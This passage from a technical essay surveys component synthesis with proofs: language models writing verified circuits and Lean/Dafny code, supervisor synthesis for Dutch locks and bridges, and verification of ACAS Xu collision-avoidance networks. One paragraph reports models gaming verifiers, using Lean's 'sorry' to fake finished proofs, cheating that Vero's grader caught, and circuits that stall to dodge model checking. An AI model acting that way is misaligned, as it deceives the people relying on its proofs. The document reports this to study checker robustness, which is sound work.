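In the detector's Verilog, a designer can replace 27 with a parameter n and get one design that works for any number of clients. *Natural Synthesis* asked the models for a design of this kind for each of the 57 families. Gemini solved about 35 without counterexamples and 38 with them, while GPT-5.5 solved about 36 in both cases.

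"Solved" is a weaker claim here than before, because no algorithm can check every parameterized design. The researchers instead model-checked each circuit for particular values of n, up to the largest in the competition. A failure at any value refutes the design, but a design that passes at every tested value may still fail at a larger one. For instance, a circuit that counts clients with a five-bit counter could work for up to 31 clients and break at 32.

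Undecidability doesn't rule out proving a particular design correct. In the detector, each bit records whether its client has signalled since the output was last on. This is true for every n, and the rest of the proof follows from it. But someone has to find this fact and write the proof.

### Code that comes with a proof

The same problem comes up constantly in software. A sorting routine, for example, has to work for lists of any length. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean generating code and a machine-checkable proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model writes code from an informal description, without a proof.

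One of their tasks is to add two numbers written as strings of bits. The specification assumes that both inputs contain only zeros and ones, and requires the result to be a string of bits whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. The model writes the code and the proof. If the verifier rejects them, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually with five attempts in total.

The benchmark covers Dafny, Rust (using the verification tool Verus) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof, and the programmer adds hints where the solver can't finish it. In Lean, the author builds the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In September 2025, nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Rust tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model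 in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

The Lean figure rose quickly. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, on which GPT-5 had scored 22.5%. With the original procedure and reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 24.6%. Yao then switched reasoning on, added a search tool for Lean's mathematics library, and kept earlier attempts in the conversation so that the model could build on them. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60% of the tasks within ten calls and 95% within fifty. On arithmetic with very large numbers, the hardest group, it solved 12 of 62 tasks within ten calls and 54 within fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from how Yao used the model.

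Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that each prove at least 84.7% of VERINA, a benchmark that makes up part of Yao's tasks. The systems didn't all work under the same conditions. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent working over repeated attempts did substantially better than GPT-5.5 did in a single attempt on LCB-Pro-Dafny, a benchmark of programming problems that require verified Dafny code.

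Whole software projects are harder to write and prove correct than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 existing projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave agents 90 minutes per project to write all the code and proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but *Vero* counts only complete projects, since the code may violate any specification that remains unproved. Most of the missing proofs concerned properties of the whole project, which need intermediate results that many proofs can share. Agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct.

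These failures matter less for a permission gate, which is closer in size to a function than to a project. Even GPT-5.5's solutions in *Vero* had a median of 65 lines of code, with more than 1,000 lines of proof. But the benchmark leaves out most requirements about sequences of events, the kind that gates and monitors have, so its results provide little evidence of how well agents would handle them.

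A proof can also be valid when the specification is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that was poorly translated from another language. If a translation of the addition task omitted the clause about the sum, a function that always returned "0" would pass with a valid proof. Other specifications are impossible to satisfy. *Vero* lets an agent submit a proof that no code can satisfy a specification, much as a reasoning model can submit a circuit for the environment. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed errors that their manual review had missed.

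### From English to temporal logic

Few engineers can write temporal logic, so *Natural Synthesis* also tested whether a model could start from an English description. The researchers wrote a description for each of the 57 families, set to the largest size in the competition, and compared the results with the original formal specification. In one test, Gemini first translated the English into a formal specification, a step called autoformalization, and then wrote a circuit for it. In the other, it wrote the circuit directly from the English.

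Both routes worked about equally well. On average over three runs, 30 of the 57 circuits met the original specification through autoformalization and 32 through the direct route. Gemini solved 38 when it started from the original formal specification.

The translations are harder to judge. Of the 57, an automatic comparison proved about 9 equivalent to the original and about 9 different. It was still inconclusive after 30 minutes for 26, and for the remaining 13 the model failed to produce a well-formed specification in three attempts. These results don't give a reliable error rate, because the comparison settled only 18 translations and those were probably the simpler ones.

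A translation can also differ from the original without being wrong. The English description of the detector allows the output to come on only "after" all clients have signalled, but in the original formula it may come on in the same tick as the last signal. Someone who read "after" as "in a later tick" would write a stricter formula, and the detector described above would violate it.

The circuits show the risk more clearly. About 34 of them met the specification the model had written, but only about 26 of these also met the original. For the other eight or so, the checker proved that the circuit met the model's specification, but not that it did what was described in English. The researchers could notice this because they had the original specification. An engineer who starts from English doesn't have one, and has to read the generated formula and decide whether it matches what they meant.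 The same problem arises when a model translates a company's permission rules for AI agents.

### What users still have to trust

The doubly exponential lower bound still holds, but it applies to methods that must give an answer for every specification, and a reasoning model is allowed to fail. GPT-5.5 failed on 119 of the competition problems, and such a failure leaves open whether a design exists. For some specifications, every correct circuit is enormous. The component that remembers door codes, for example, needs about a trillion bits of memory for 40-bit codes. Reasoning models make synthesis practical for more problems because many useful circuits have short descriptions even when they have a huge number of states.

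Checking is now often the harder step, even though it takes much less computation than synthesis in the worst case. The checker nuXmv timed out on many circuits that the models had written within minutes. A designer can't use such a circuit as a proved component, even if it is correct.

This kind of synthesis still depends on training, but the training moves from the component to the tool that writes it. GPT-5.5 can write these circuits because OpenAI trained it to reason. The move improves safety because the checker rejects the circuit writer's mistakes, so bad training mostly wastes the designer's time, whereas a badly trained monitor misses violations once it is in use. Circuits that GPT-5.5 has already written keep their proofs even if OpenAI changes or withdraws the model.

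The gain depends on a checker that the model can't get around, and models do try. Bursuc and colleagues had to block solutions that used commands that switch off the proof checker, such as Lean's *sorry*, which marks an unfinished proof as finished. In *Vero*, the grader had rejected 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved because of cheating. Egolf and colleagues guarded against circuits that get stuck. Temporal logic describes infinite runs, so a circuit that stops has no infinite run that could violate the specification, and a model checker without the right setting would accept it.

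Results also depend on the rules for what counts as a proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that used Claude Opus 5 to solve all 100 tasks in a set of Lean proofs about software. But only 96 of the solutions passed under a stricter policy on axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's kernel is at least small enough for experts to examine closely. Trusting a circuit from *Natural Synthesis* means relying on Yosys, a format converter and nuXmv, which are much larger programs.

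Even a perfect checker enforces only the specification, and it would have accepted the arbiter that ignored its clients' requests. A reasoning model was trained on many circuits written by engineers and may well produce a sensible design more often than a game-solving algorithm does, but no proof covers that choice. If the model is unreliable or someone has tampered with it, it can produce the worst design the specification allows. A designer who leaves part of the behaviour unspecified therefore still relies on a trained model for that part.

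## Lock and bridge controllers generated for Dutch waterways

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency for roads and waterways, is responsible for locks, movable bridges and tunnels, many of which need renovation in the coming decades. Each has a supervisory controller, which reads the sensors and determines which motors and lights may operate. A mistake in the controller can open a bridge while a car is crossing it. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have worked with the agency for years on generating these controllers from requirements. The method would replace programming by hand rather than training, since nobody trains lock controllers from examples.

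The controllers are generated using supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced in 1987. *Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, gives an accessible account. An engineer describes the machinery, called the plant, with automata that model everything its parts can physically do. Requirement automata describe what the parts are allowed to do. All the automata run together, and an event that several of them share must happen in all of them at once. If a plant automaton that shares the event cannot take it in its current state, the event is physically impossible. If only a requirement automaton rules it out, the event is possible but forbidden, and the supervisor has to prevent it.

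The supervisor can prevent only controllable events, such as starting a motor. Uncontrollable events, such as a change in a sensor reading, happen whether or not the requirements allow them.

### A bridge with twelve states

Take a drawbridge with a traffic light, a barrier and a deck. The light is red or green, the barrier is open or closed, and the deck is down, starting or raised. Starting the motor takes the deck from "down" to "starting". The deck then lifts off the road and nothing can stop it, so the step from "starting" to "raised" is uncontrollable. The other events are controllable. This plant has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, and there are two requirements:

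*never (deck raised and barrier open)*

*never (barrier closed and light green)*

The requirements exclude five states and leave seven. In two of the seven, the motor has started while the barrier is open. Neither state violates a requirement yet, but the deck is about to lift, so the algorithm removes both. In a larger plant, it would keep removing states until no uncontrollable event led from a remaining state to a removed one.

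The engineer also marks the states to which the plant must always be able to return. Here there is one, with the deck down, the barrier open and the light green. The algorithm removes any state from which no permitted sequence of events leads to a marked state. All five remaining states pass, and the supervisor blocks exactly those controllable events that would leave this set:

- The motor may start only when the barrier is closed.
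- The barrier may close only when the light is red, and open only when the deck is down.
- The light may turn green only when the barrier is open.

This is the least restrictive supervisor, because any supervisor that blocked less would allow a violation or let the bridge get stuck. When the light is red and the barrier is open, the operator can still choose between closing the barrier and letting traffic go again, whereas reactive synthesis would pick one permitted behaviour.

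The marked state matters when a requirement is wrong. Suppose the engineer adds that the barrier may open only when the light is green. A closed barrier could then never open again, because the light has to stay red while the barrier is closed. The algorithm therefore removes all three states with a closed barrier. The new supervisor satisfies every requirement, but no ship can pass because the barrier never closes and the deck never rises. An engineer who reads the result can spot the mistake, because the condition for closing the barrier has become "false".

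The guarantee that the system can return to a marked state is also weaker than a liveness property, because the bridge can always reopen to cars but may never do so. In *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, Goorden, Moormann and colleagues call this guarantee a rather limited notion and list stronger ones as a research challenge.

### One night on the Oisterwijksebaan bridge

The Oisterwijksebaan bridge in Tilburg rotates to let ships through the Wilhelmina canal. It has 39 actuators (outputs that drive motors, brakes and lamps), 51 sensor inputs and 26 operator commands. The researchers modelled it with 82 small automata, most with two to five states.

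Rijkswaterstaat had already written 22 safety requirements in plain language, such as that the motor will only start when the barriers are closed. The researchers turned them into 48 conditions on events. There are more conditions than requirements because a requirement about "a" traffic light for ships applies to eight lights. Another 118 conditions cover ordinary operation, for example that a motor stops when it reaches its end position.

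Machinery like this runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs every few milliseconds. Safety standards call for a safety PLC when the machinery operates near people. A safety PLC keeps the safety functions in a separate program with its own certified inputs and outputs. The researchers developed a method that divides a synthesized supervisor between the regular program and the safety program, and they proved that the division does not change the supervisor's behaviour. Their division differed from the engineers' in only four inputs. The engineers had assigned these to the safety program, which never used them, and agreed that they belonged in the regular program.

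A supervisor only blocks events, while a controller also has to cause them. The generated program performs permitted events until none are left, then waits for input from a sensor or the operator. On the twelve-state bridge, such a program could switch the light between red and green forever. The model of the real bridge avoids this by requiring an operator's command before an actuator starts or a ship's traffic light changes. Synthesis doesn't guarantee that the program settles, or that it settles in the same state whichever permitted event it performs first. Engineers have to establish both properties separately, and change the requirements if either fails.

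The code took up about 100 kilobytes. For the test, Rijkswaterstaat closed the bridge to traffic for one night, and the generated code replaced the existing program. Professional operators noticed no difference, and the bridge passed all the acceptance tests the researchers ran.

Fokkink and colleagues describe this as successful use in "real-life operation". The hardware was real, but the phrase could suggest that the generated code stayed on the bridge. The bridge was still using the hand-made version when the researchers published their comparison. The test shows that generated code can run a real bridge, but not that it is safer than the hand-made code. Operators couldn't tell the two apart, and one night is too short to encounter rare faults.

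### Why 10^57 states were manageable

Lock III, also in Tilburg, has a single chamber that raises and lowers ships between two water levels. Its gates, valves, lights, sensors and buttons have about 6 × 10^32 possible combinations of states. Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues synthesized a supervisor for it from 234 conditions in a few seconds on a laptop (*Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock*). The Algera complex near Rotterdam combines a lock with a drawbridge over it. Its model has 239 components, 491 requirements and 2.3 × 10^57 states, and synthesis took about 35 minutes, compared with 21 hours for the AMBA arbiter for twelve masters.

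The lock requirements are much simpler than general temporal logic formulas. A typical one concerns the paddles, which are shutters that let water through the gates. The paddles on one side may open only when at least one set of gates on the other side is closed, along with its paddles. The controller can enforce this using only the current state of the sensors and actuators, so the tool never has to turn a formula about the future into an automaton. The requirement fits on a few lines as a condition on that state, whereas an automaton for it would need 2.8 × 10^11 states.

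It doesn't have to construct a strategy either, which took most of the time for the AMBA arbiter. The researchers used a modelling language and toolset called CIF, which is now part of the open-source Eclipse ESCET project. CIF keeps the engineer's models as they are and adds one condition to each controllable event. Like the AMBA tool, it uses binary decision diagrams, which store these conditions. For Lock III, Goorden and colleagues report that a bad variable order in the diagrams can increase synthesis time from a few seconds to a few hours.

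The structure of a lock also helps. The gates interact with the lights and the water level, but most pairs of components have no requirement in common. A tool can therefore build a small supervisor for each group of related components and allow an event only if all the relevant supervisors allow it. To help with this, the researchers split requirements into smaller ones. For example, they split one rule for Lock III, which forbids opening a gate unless the water is level and the gates and valves on the other side are closed, into 13 rules. They also split components and gave special treatment to the stop buttons, which affect almost everything. The small supervisors have 7.7 × 10^8 states in total, compared with about 6 × 10^24 for a single supervisor of the whole lock.

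Small supervisors can still block one another. Each may be able to return to its own marked state even though they can never all do so at once. Checking the whole lock for this would require much of the computation that the split avoided. *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis* describes a way to find components that cannot cause such a conflict. For Lock III, this removes 27 of the 51 components from the check. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) applies this approach to the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a road tunnel south of Rotterdam.

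The engineers' knowledge may matter as much as any of these techniques. Rijkswaterstaat has strict rules for how its contractors structure requirements, and its engineers already wrote them in terms of particular sensors and motors. On the Algera complex, the algorithm had to add conditions for only two kinds of event, opening the gates and closing the paddles. Both additions followed from a requirement that the paddles be open whenever their gate is not closed. The engineers' own conditions were enough for every other event, so they had already written most of the controller. For those events, synthesis was useful mainly because it proved that the conditions didn't conflict.

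The method has limits even in this favourable setting. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) tests CIF on 23 industrial and academic models and concludes that complex models still need faster algorithms. It also states that nobody has yet applied supervisor synthesis from temporal logic to a case of industrial size.

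### Errors in the requirements and the model

Even with synthesis, the engineers did a good deal of work by hand. They modelled the plant, translated the requirements, decided which ones were safety requirements, and connected the model's events to the controller's electrical contacts. They also had to check that the requirements described what they wanted.

The requirements for the Algera complex turned out to be incomplete. The researchers connected the synthesized supervisor to an animated simulation and ran Rijkswaterstaat's factory acceptance tests for normal operation and emergency stops. One test failed because the requirements allowed the seaward lock gates to close while the bridge's traffic lights still showed green, which tells ships they may leave the lock. The supervisor was unsafe even though it met its full specification. Rijkswaterstaat has since added the missing rule to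 its safety requirements. The researchers found the gap only because whoever wrote the tests had thought of this situation.

Another error, in Lock III, came from copying and pasting several requirements, which referred to stop button 4 instead of stop button 3. Goorden and colleagues found it with a table that shows which components have requirements in common. The four stop buttons do similar jobs, so their rows should have looked similar, but the row for button 3 was different. In other case studies, the researchers found missing requirements by looking at components that shared no requirements with the rest of the system.

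The plant model can also be wrong. Suppose it allows a barrier's sensor to report "closed" even though the barrier's motor has never run. The algorithm may then rely on an impossible sequence of events to prove that the bridge can always return to its marked state, and the real bridge could get stuck. The engineers therefore add rules that link each sensor to the actuator it measures.

A model must also include faults for the guarantee to cover them. For the Algera bridge, researchers synthesized a supervisor from a model in which components can fail. It keeps the bridge working when one of a pair of stop signs breaks, and allows restricted operation when one of a pair of barriers sticks closed. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) extends this work to code that engineers tested on an actual bridge.

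Every moving part must halt when an operator presses the emergency stop, but synthesis largely cannot ensure this. A supervisor can forbid new movements, but it cannot guarantee that a required action happens. For Algera, the researchers gave the moving parts a special stop event and tested it in simulation, which covers only some of the possible situations. Hendriks and colleagues recommend model checking for stronger liveness guarantees and for timing, and CIF can export its models to two model checkers.

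### What runs today

Most of the projects stopped before the generated code reached a real installation.

| Installation | Furthest published test of the synthesized controller |
|---|---|
| Oisterwijksebaan bridge | Controlled the real bridge for one night |
| Lock III | Controlled a simplified laboratory version of the lock |
| Prinses Marijke complex (two locks and a floodgate) | Ran on control hardware connected to a simulated plant |
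| Algera complex | Simulation |
| Eerste Heinenoord and King Willem-Alexander tunnels | Validation of the supervisor model |

Reijnen and colleagues tested their controller while Lock III was still under construction. The full supervisor produced about 12,000 lines of PLC code, while the laboratory version, which had fewer sensors, used 4,900. *Design of a Supervisor Platform for Movable Bridges* (2020) describes how the researchers also built models for a family of seventeen bridges from standard modules. No Dutch lock, bridge or tunnel is known to run on generated code in daily service.

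*Rijkswaterstaat, TNO-ESI and TUE improve control requirements in tenders* (Roos, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Rijkswaterstaat would use synthesis to work out the control requirements for renovations of movable bridges and locks before inviting bids. Contractors still write the control software. The decision followed pilots that included the swing bridges at Den Oever and the Stevin lock, according to *Successful collaboration with RWS*, an article by TNO-ESI, an applied research institute that helps to develop the tools. The article quotes the agency's programme manager as saying that the method saves a lot of time, but gives no measurements.

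Rijkswaterstaat will include the models in its tender documents, so contractors will start from requirements that an algorithm has checked for conflicts and operators have tried out in simulation. But the proof applies only to the synthesized supervisor, so a contractor who programs the controller by hand can still introduce errors. Generating the code as well would avoid those errors, but the agency was still exploring this when it made the decision.

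## Aircraft collision avoidance: a computed table and its neural replacement

Unlike a lock supervisor, which can always refuse to move anything, a collision avoidance system cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and its success depends partly on the other pilot. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers started work in the 1970s and based its rules on the geometry of flight paths. The US Federal Aviation Administration later began a complete redesign, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in which a computer calculates the advice from a probabilistic model and stores it in a table. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers also trained neural networks to imitate the table, so the same function exists in both forms.

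### How the table is made

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. A state describes an encounter between two aircraft, including the distance between them, their speeds and the previous advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and "clear of conflict", which does not restrict the pilot. The probabilities describe how the two aircraft may climb, descend or turn. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. An advisory has a small cost, because unnecessary ones disturb pilots.

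Dynamic programming then computes the expected total cost *Q* of giving advisory *a* in state *s*:

*Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)*

Here *s′* is a possible next state and *a′* the advisory given there. The algorithm works backwards from outcomes with a known cost, such as a collision. In flight, the system looks up the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

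Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. In some state, the chance of a collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 0.005 without the advisory and 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 with it. The optimal table therefore issues no advisory, although one would prevent four out of five collisions. If the penalty for an advisory were 0.001 instead, the optimal table would issue it.

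Minimizing expected cost is therefore different from synthesis from a safety specification, even though both compute a component from a model. Reactive synthesis would look for a strategy that guarantees *always not collision* whatever the other aircraft does. No such strategy exists, because a faster aircraft can chase a slower one, and two aircraft may already be too close to turn away. The designers of ACAS X used probabilities where synthesis would need an environment assumption. That is a sensible way to handle an unpredictable pilot, but it doesn't rule out any particular collision, even an avoidable one.

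### Checking the table against safe regions

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues wrote a safety specification afterwards and compared the table with it. They worked with the ACAS X development team on the version for airliners, which gives only vertical advice.

For each advisory, the researchers derived a "safe region", the set of encounters in which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a pilot who, after a short delay, follows the advisory with at least a certain acceleration. Under these assumptions, a descending aircraft told to climb follows a parabola until it reaches the advised rate, then a straight line. The safe region in this case contains the intruder positions that stay clear of this path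 and everything above it. The researchers proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

They then checked the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points, assuming that the pilot reacts after three seconds. At 2.3% of the points, more than 15 billion, the table's advice was not provably safe although another advisory would have been. At the other 97.7%, either the table's advice was provably safe or no advisory was. The published figure combines these two groups, so it doesn't show what share of the table is safe. The 2.3% is also not a failure rate in flight, because some grid points describe much rarer encounters than others.

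In one counterexample, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, the aircraft pass each other after about 22 seconds with roughly 1,000 feet between them. But the table's advisory is not to climb, so the pilot levels off and the intruder descends into a near collision. The researchers traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the development team then began improving. In another case, the intruder is 1,000 feet above and only 150 feet away horizontally, descending fast, and the table gives no advisory. If the pilot climbs during the next second, even the strongest advisory to descend comes too late.

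Many of the counterexamples would not end in a collision. In the model, the pilot follows the same advisory forever, but ACAS X can change its advisory every second and would often have corrected itself. The check also misses some possible errors because it covers only the grid points. Between them, interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best one at any surrounding point. The later *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game, as reactive synthesis does.

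Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The table would choose only among advisories that the safe regions allow, as an operator chooses among the actions a lock supervisor permits. The developers could give unsafe advisories a penalty large enough to rule them out when they compute the table, or have a separate component replace unsafe advice in flight, as a shield does. About a dozen short formulas describe the safe regions for a pilot who reacts at once, while the table has tens of millions of entries. A component built from these formulas would be correct by construction, but only for straight flight and perfect sensors, and people had to derive the formulas by hand.

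### Why forty-five networks replaced the table

For ACAS Xu, the problem was storage. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table of horizontal advice, which tells the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or not at all. Dynamic programming had produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and removing entries where the values change smoothly reduced it to just over 2 GB, for 120 million states with five values each. A modern computer can easily store that, but older certified aircraft hardware needed a version below about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

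| Form of the ACAS Xu table | Storage | Time per advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Output of dynamic programming | Hundreds of GB | Not reported |
| Reduced table | Over 2 GB | 1 |
| One large network | 2.4 MB | 50 |
| 45 small networks | About the same as the large network | 0.97 |

A single network solved the storage problem but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. This was too slow for older hardware that may have to process 30 intruders every second. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Only one network has to run for a given encounter.

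The networks learned to reproduce the numbers in the table. Small errors in these numbers matter if they change which advisory is best, so the researchers penalized such errors more heavily. With the heavier penalty, the network gave the same turning advice as the table in 90 to 94% of the relevant states, compared with 72 to 74% under ordinary training.

Julian and colleagues tested the networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The first set of 45 networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table. One reason was a sharp jump in the table's values, which a network represents poorly. The researchers removed the jump from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output. They also changed the training to account for corrections that ACAS Xu makes to the values in flight. After these changes, the probability of a near collision was 0.0145% per encounter,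 against 0.0147% for the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. In some encounters they did better than the table because their output varies smoothly where the table's values jump between entries.

These are good results, but only for the simulated encounters. Since the networks imitate the table, they may also have learned its mistakes.

### What Reluplex proved about single outputs

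The ACAS Xu networks became the standard test for training a network and then verifying it after Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of an early prototype. Each of the prototype's 45 networks has 300 internal units called ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units receive a positive number, the network is a set of linear equations, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input violates a property. But there are 2^300 combinations of positive and negative, or about 10^90.

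Reluplex avoids going through them all. It searches for an input that violates the property, letting some units temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only if it has to repair the same unit five times. In one case the unit receives a positive number, and in the other it doesn't. In the experiments, the number of nested splits stayed well below 300. If the search ends without finding a violating input, the property holds for the whole region of inputs.

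The researchers checked ten properties. One requires the networks never to output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested. Reluplex also proved five other properties for every network they applied to. It proved another for 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. One property remained undecided. Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours.

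The remaining two properties were false. For one, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other property was itself wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers judged the violations acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

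Reluplex computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not fully guaranteed. A more basic limit is that the proofs concern only one answer from one network. A network proven to always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead may still advise it too late, or advise the opposite turn a few seconds later.

### From single outputs to whole flights

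Whether two aircraft collide depends on a closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop for the same prototype. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, all of which favoured the system.

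Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all near-collision states into about 1.3 million cells and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory. They kept only the positions where the network gives that advisory, and repeated the step. If no positions are left, the aircraft can't reach that cell. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete flight that ends in a near collision. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network.

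The search usually found a near collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one flight, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network advises a turn that takes it back into the path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network.

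Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft were approaching each other in altitude as well, a batch contained 0.07 near collisions on average. Even 100 batches produced no near collision in which the aircraft using the system flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

The paper proves safety when that aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs and only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft can approach each other by more than 2,000 feet in a second, so they could pass through a near collision between checks. The paper's title attributes the collisions to the neural compression, but the paper doesn't apply the same analysis to the table. Accurate compression would not have prevented at least one of the collisions, because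 the aircraft was too slow to avoid the intruder even by turning as soon as the intruder came into range.

Rounding the inputs makes the network behave like a large table again. An analyst can then check the network, whatever its size or internal structure, by running it on every grid point. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier.

### How far network verification reaches in 2026

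Proofs that took Reluplex days are now routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems combine the same ten properties with the 45 networks. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second in the competition overall. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

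Larger networks are harder to verify, even for weaker properties. In the image benchmarks, the usual property is that small changes to the pixels of one image don't change the network's answer. The hardest of these benchmarks uses networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify, and the best tool solved 63% of it. One of these networks classifies 84% of test images correctly, but its developers could prove for only 66% that the answer is correct and stays the same under small changes. Such proofs also don't rule out the network misclassifying a new image before any pixels are changed.

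Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, did so once. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

### Certificates for the whole loop

Researchers now often train a controller together with a certificate, a function that turns a claim about all future steps into a condition on a single step. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number *V(x)* to each state *x*. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If *g(x)* is the state one step after *x* under the controller, the condition is

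*V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target*

For example, if a controller halves a drone's distance *x* from its landing point at each step, *V(x) = x²* falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the drone approaches the landing point. For collision avoidance, the natural certificate is a barrier function. It is negative in every starting state and positive in every collision, and no step may take the system from a negative value to zero or above. If this condition holds for every state, no flight that starts safely can end in a collision, however long it lasts, which the Reluplex proofs do not establish.

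Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to check such a condition when the controller, the certificate and the model of the surroundings are all neural networks. The verifier treats *V(x) − V(g(x))* as one function and has to prove that it is positive throughout a box of states. To do this, it computes a linear function that lies below the original everywhere in the box. If the linear function is positive throughout the box, so is the original. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones, where the linear function fits more closely, and repeats the check. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. At the target, *V* cannot fall any further, so the check needs a small tolerance there.

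If the verifier finds a state that violates the condition, the developer can add it to the training data and retrain the controller and certificate. This is generate and check with training as the generator, except that the trained controller itself goes into the product, with a proof about its behaviour over time.

So far, the method works for systems with few variables. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all twelve problems about safety certificates, proving six and refuting six, for systems with two to six state variables. If a verifier must cut each variable's range into ten pieces, two variables give 100 boxes, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports certificates for six systems under limited disturbances, and notes that verification can become intractable as variables are added. *Learning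 Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains controllers with a certificate that any two runs of the system move closer together, using less precise bounds to gain speed. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) handles groups of robots and platoons of vehicles by reusing certificates between parts with the same structure, much as the Dutch engineers built small supervisors for parts of a lock.

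These proofs also depend on the world model. For one benchmark in the competition, the researchers replaced a small drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them, because this made verification easier. A proof then holds for the approximation, and someone has to bound the approximation error before the proof applies to the real drone. Zhou and colleagues include modelling error in their conditions for this reason.

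### When training was worth it

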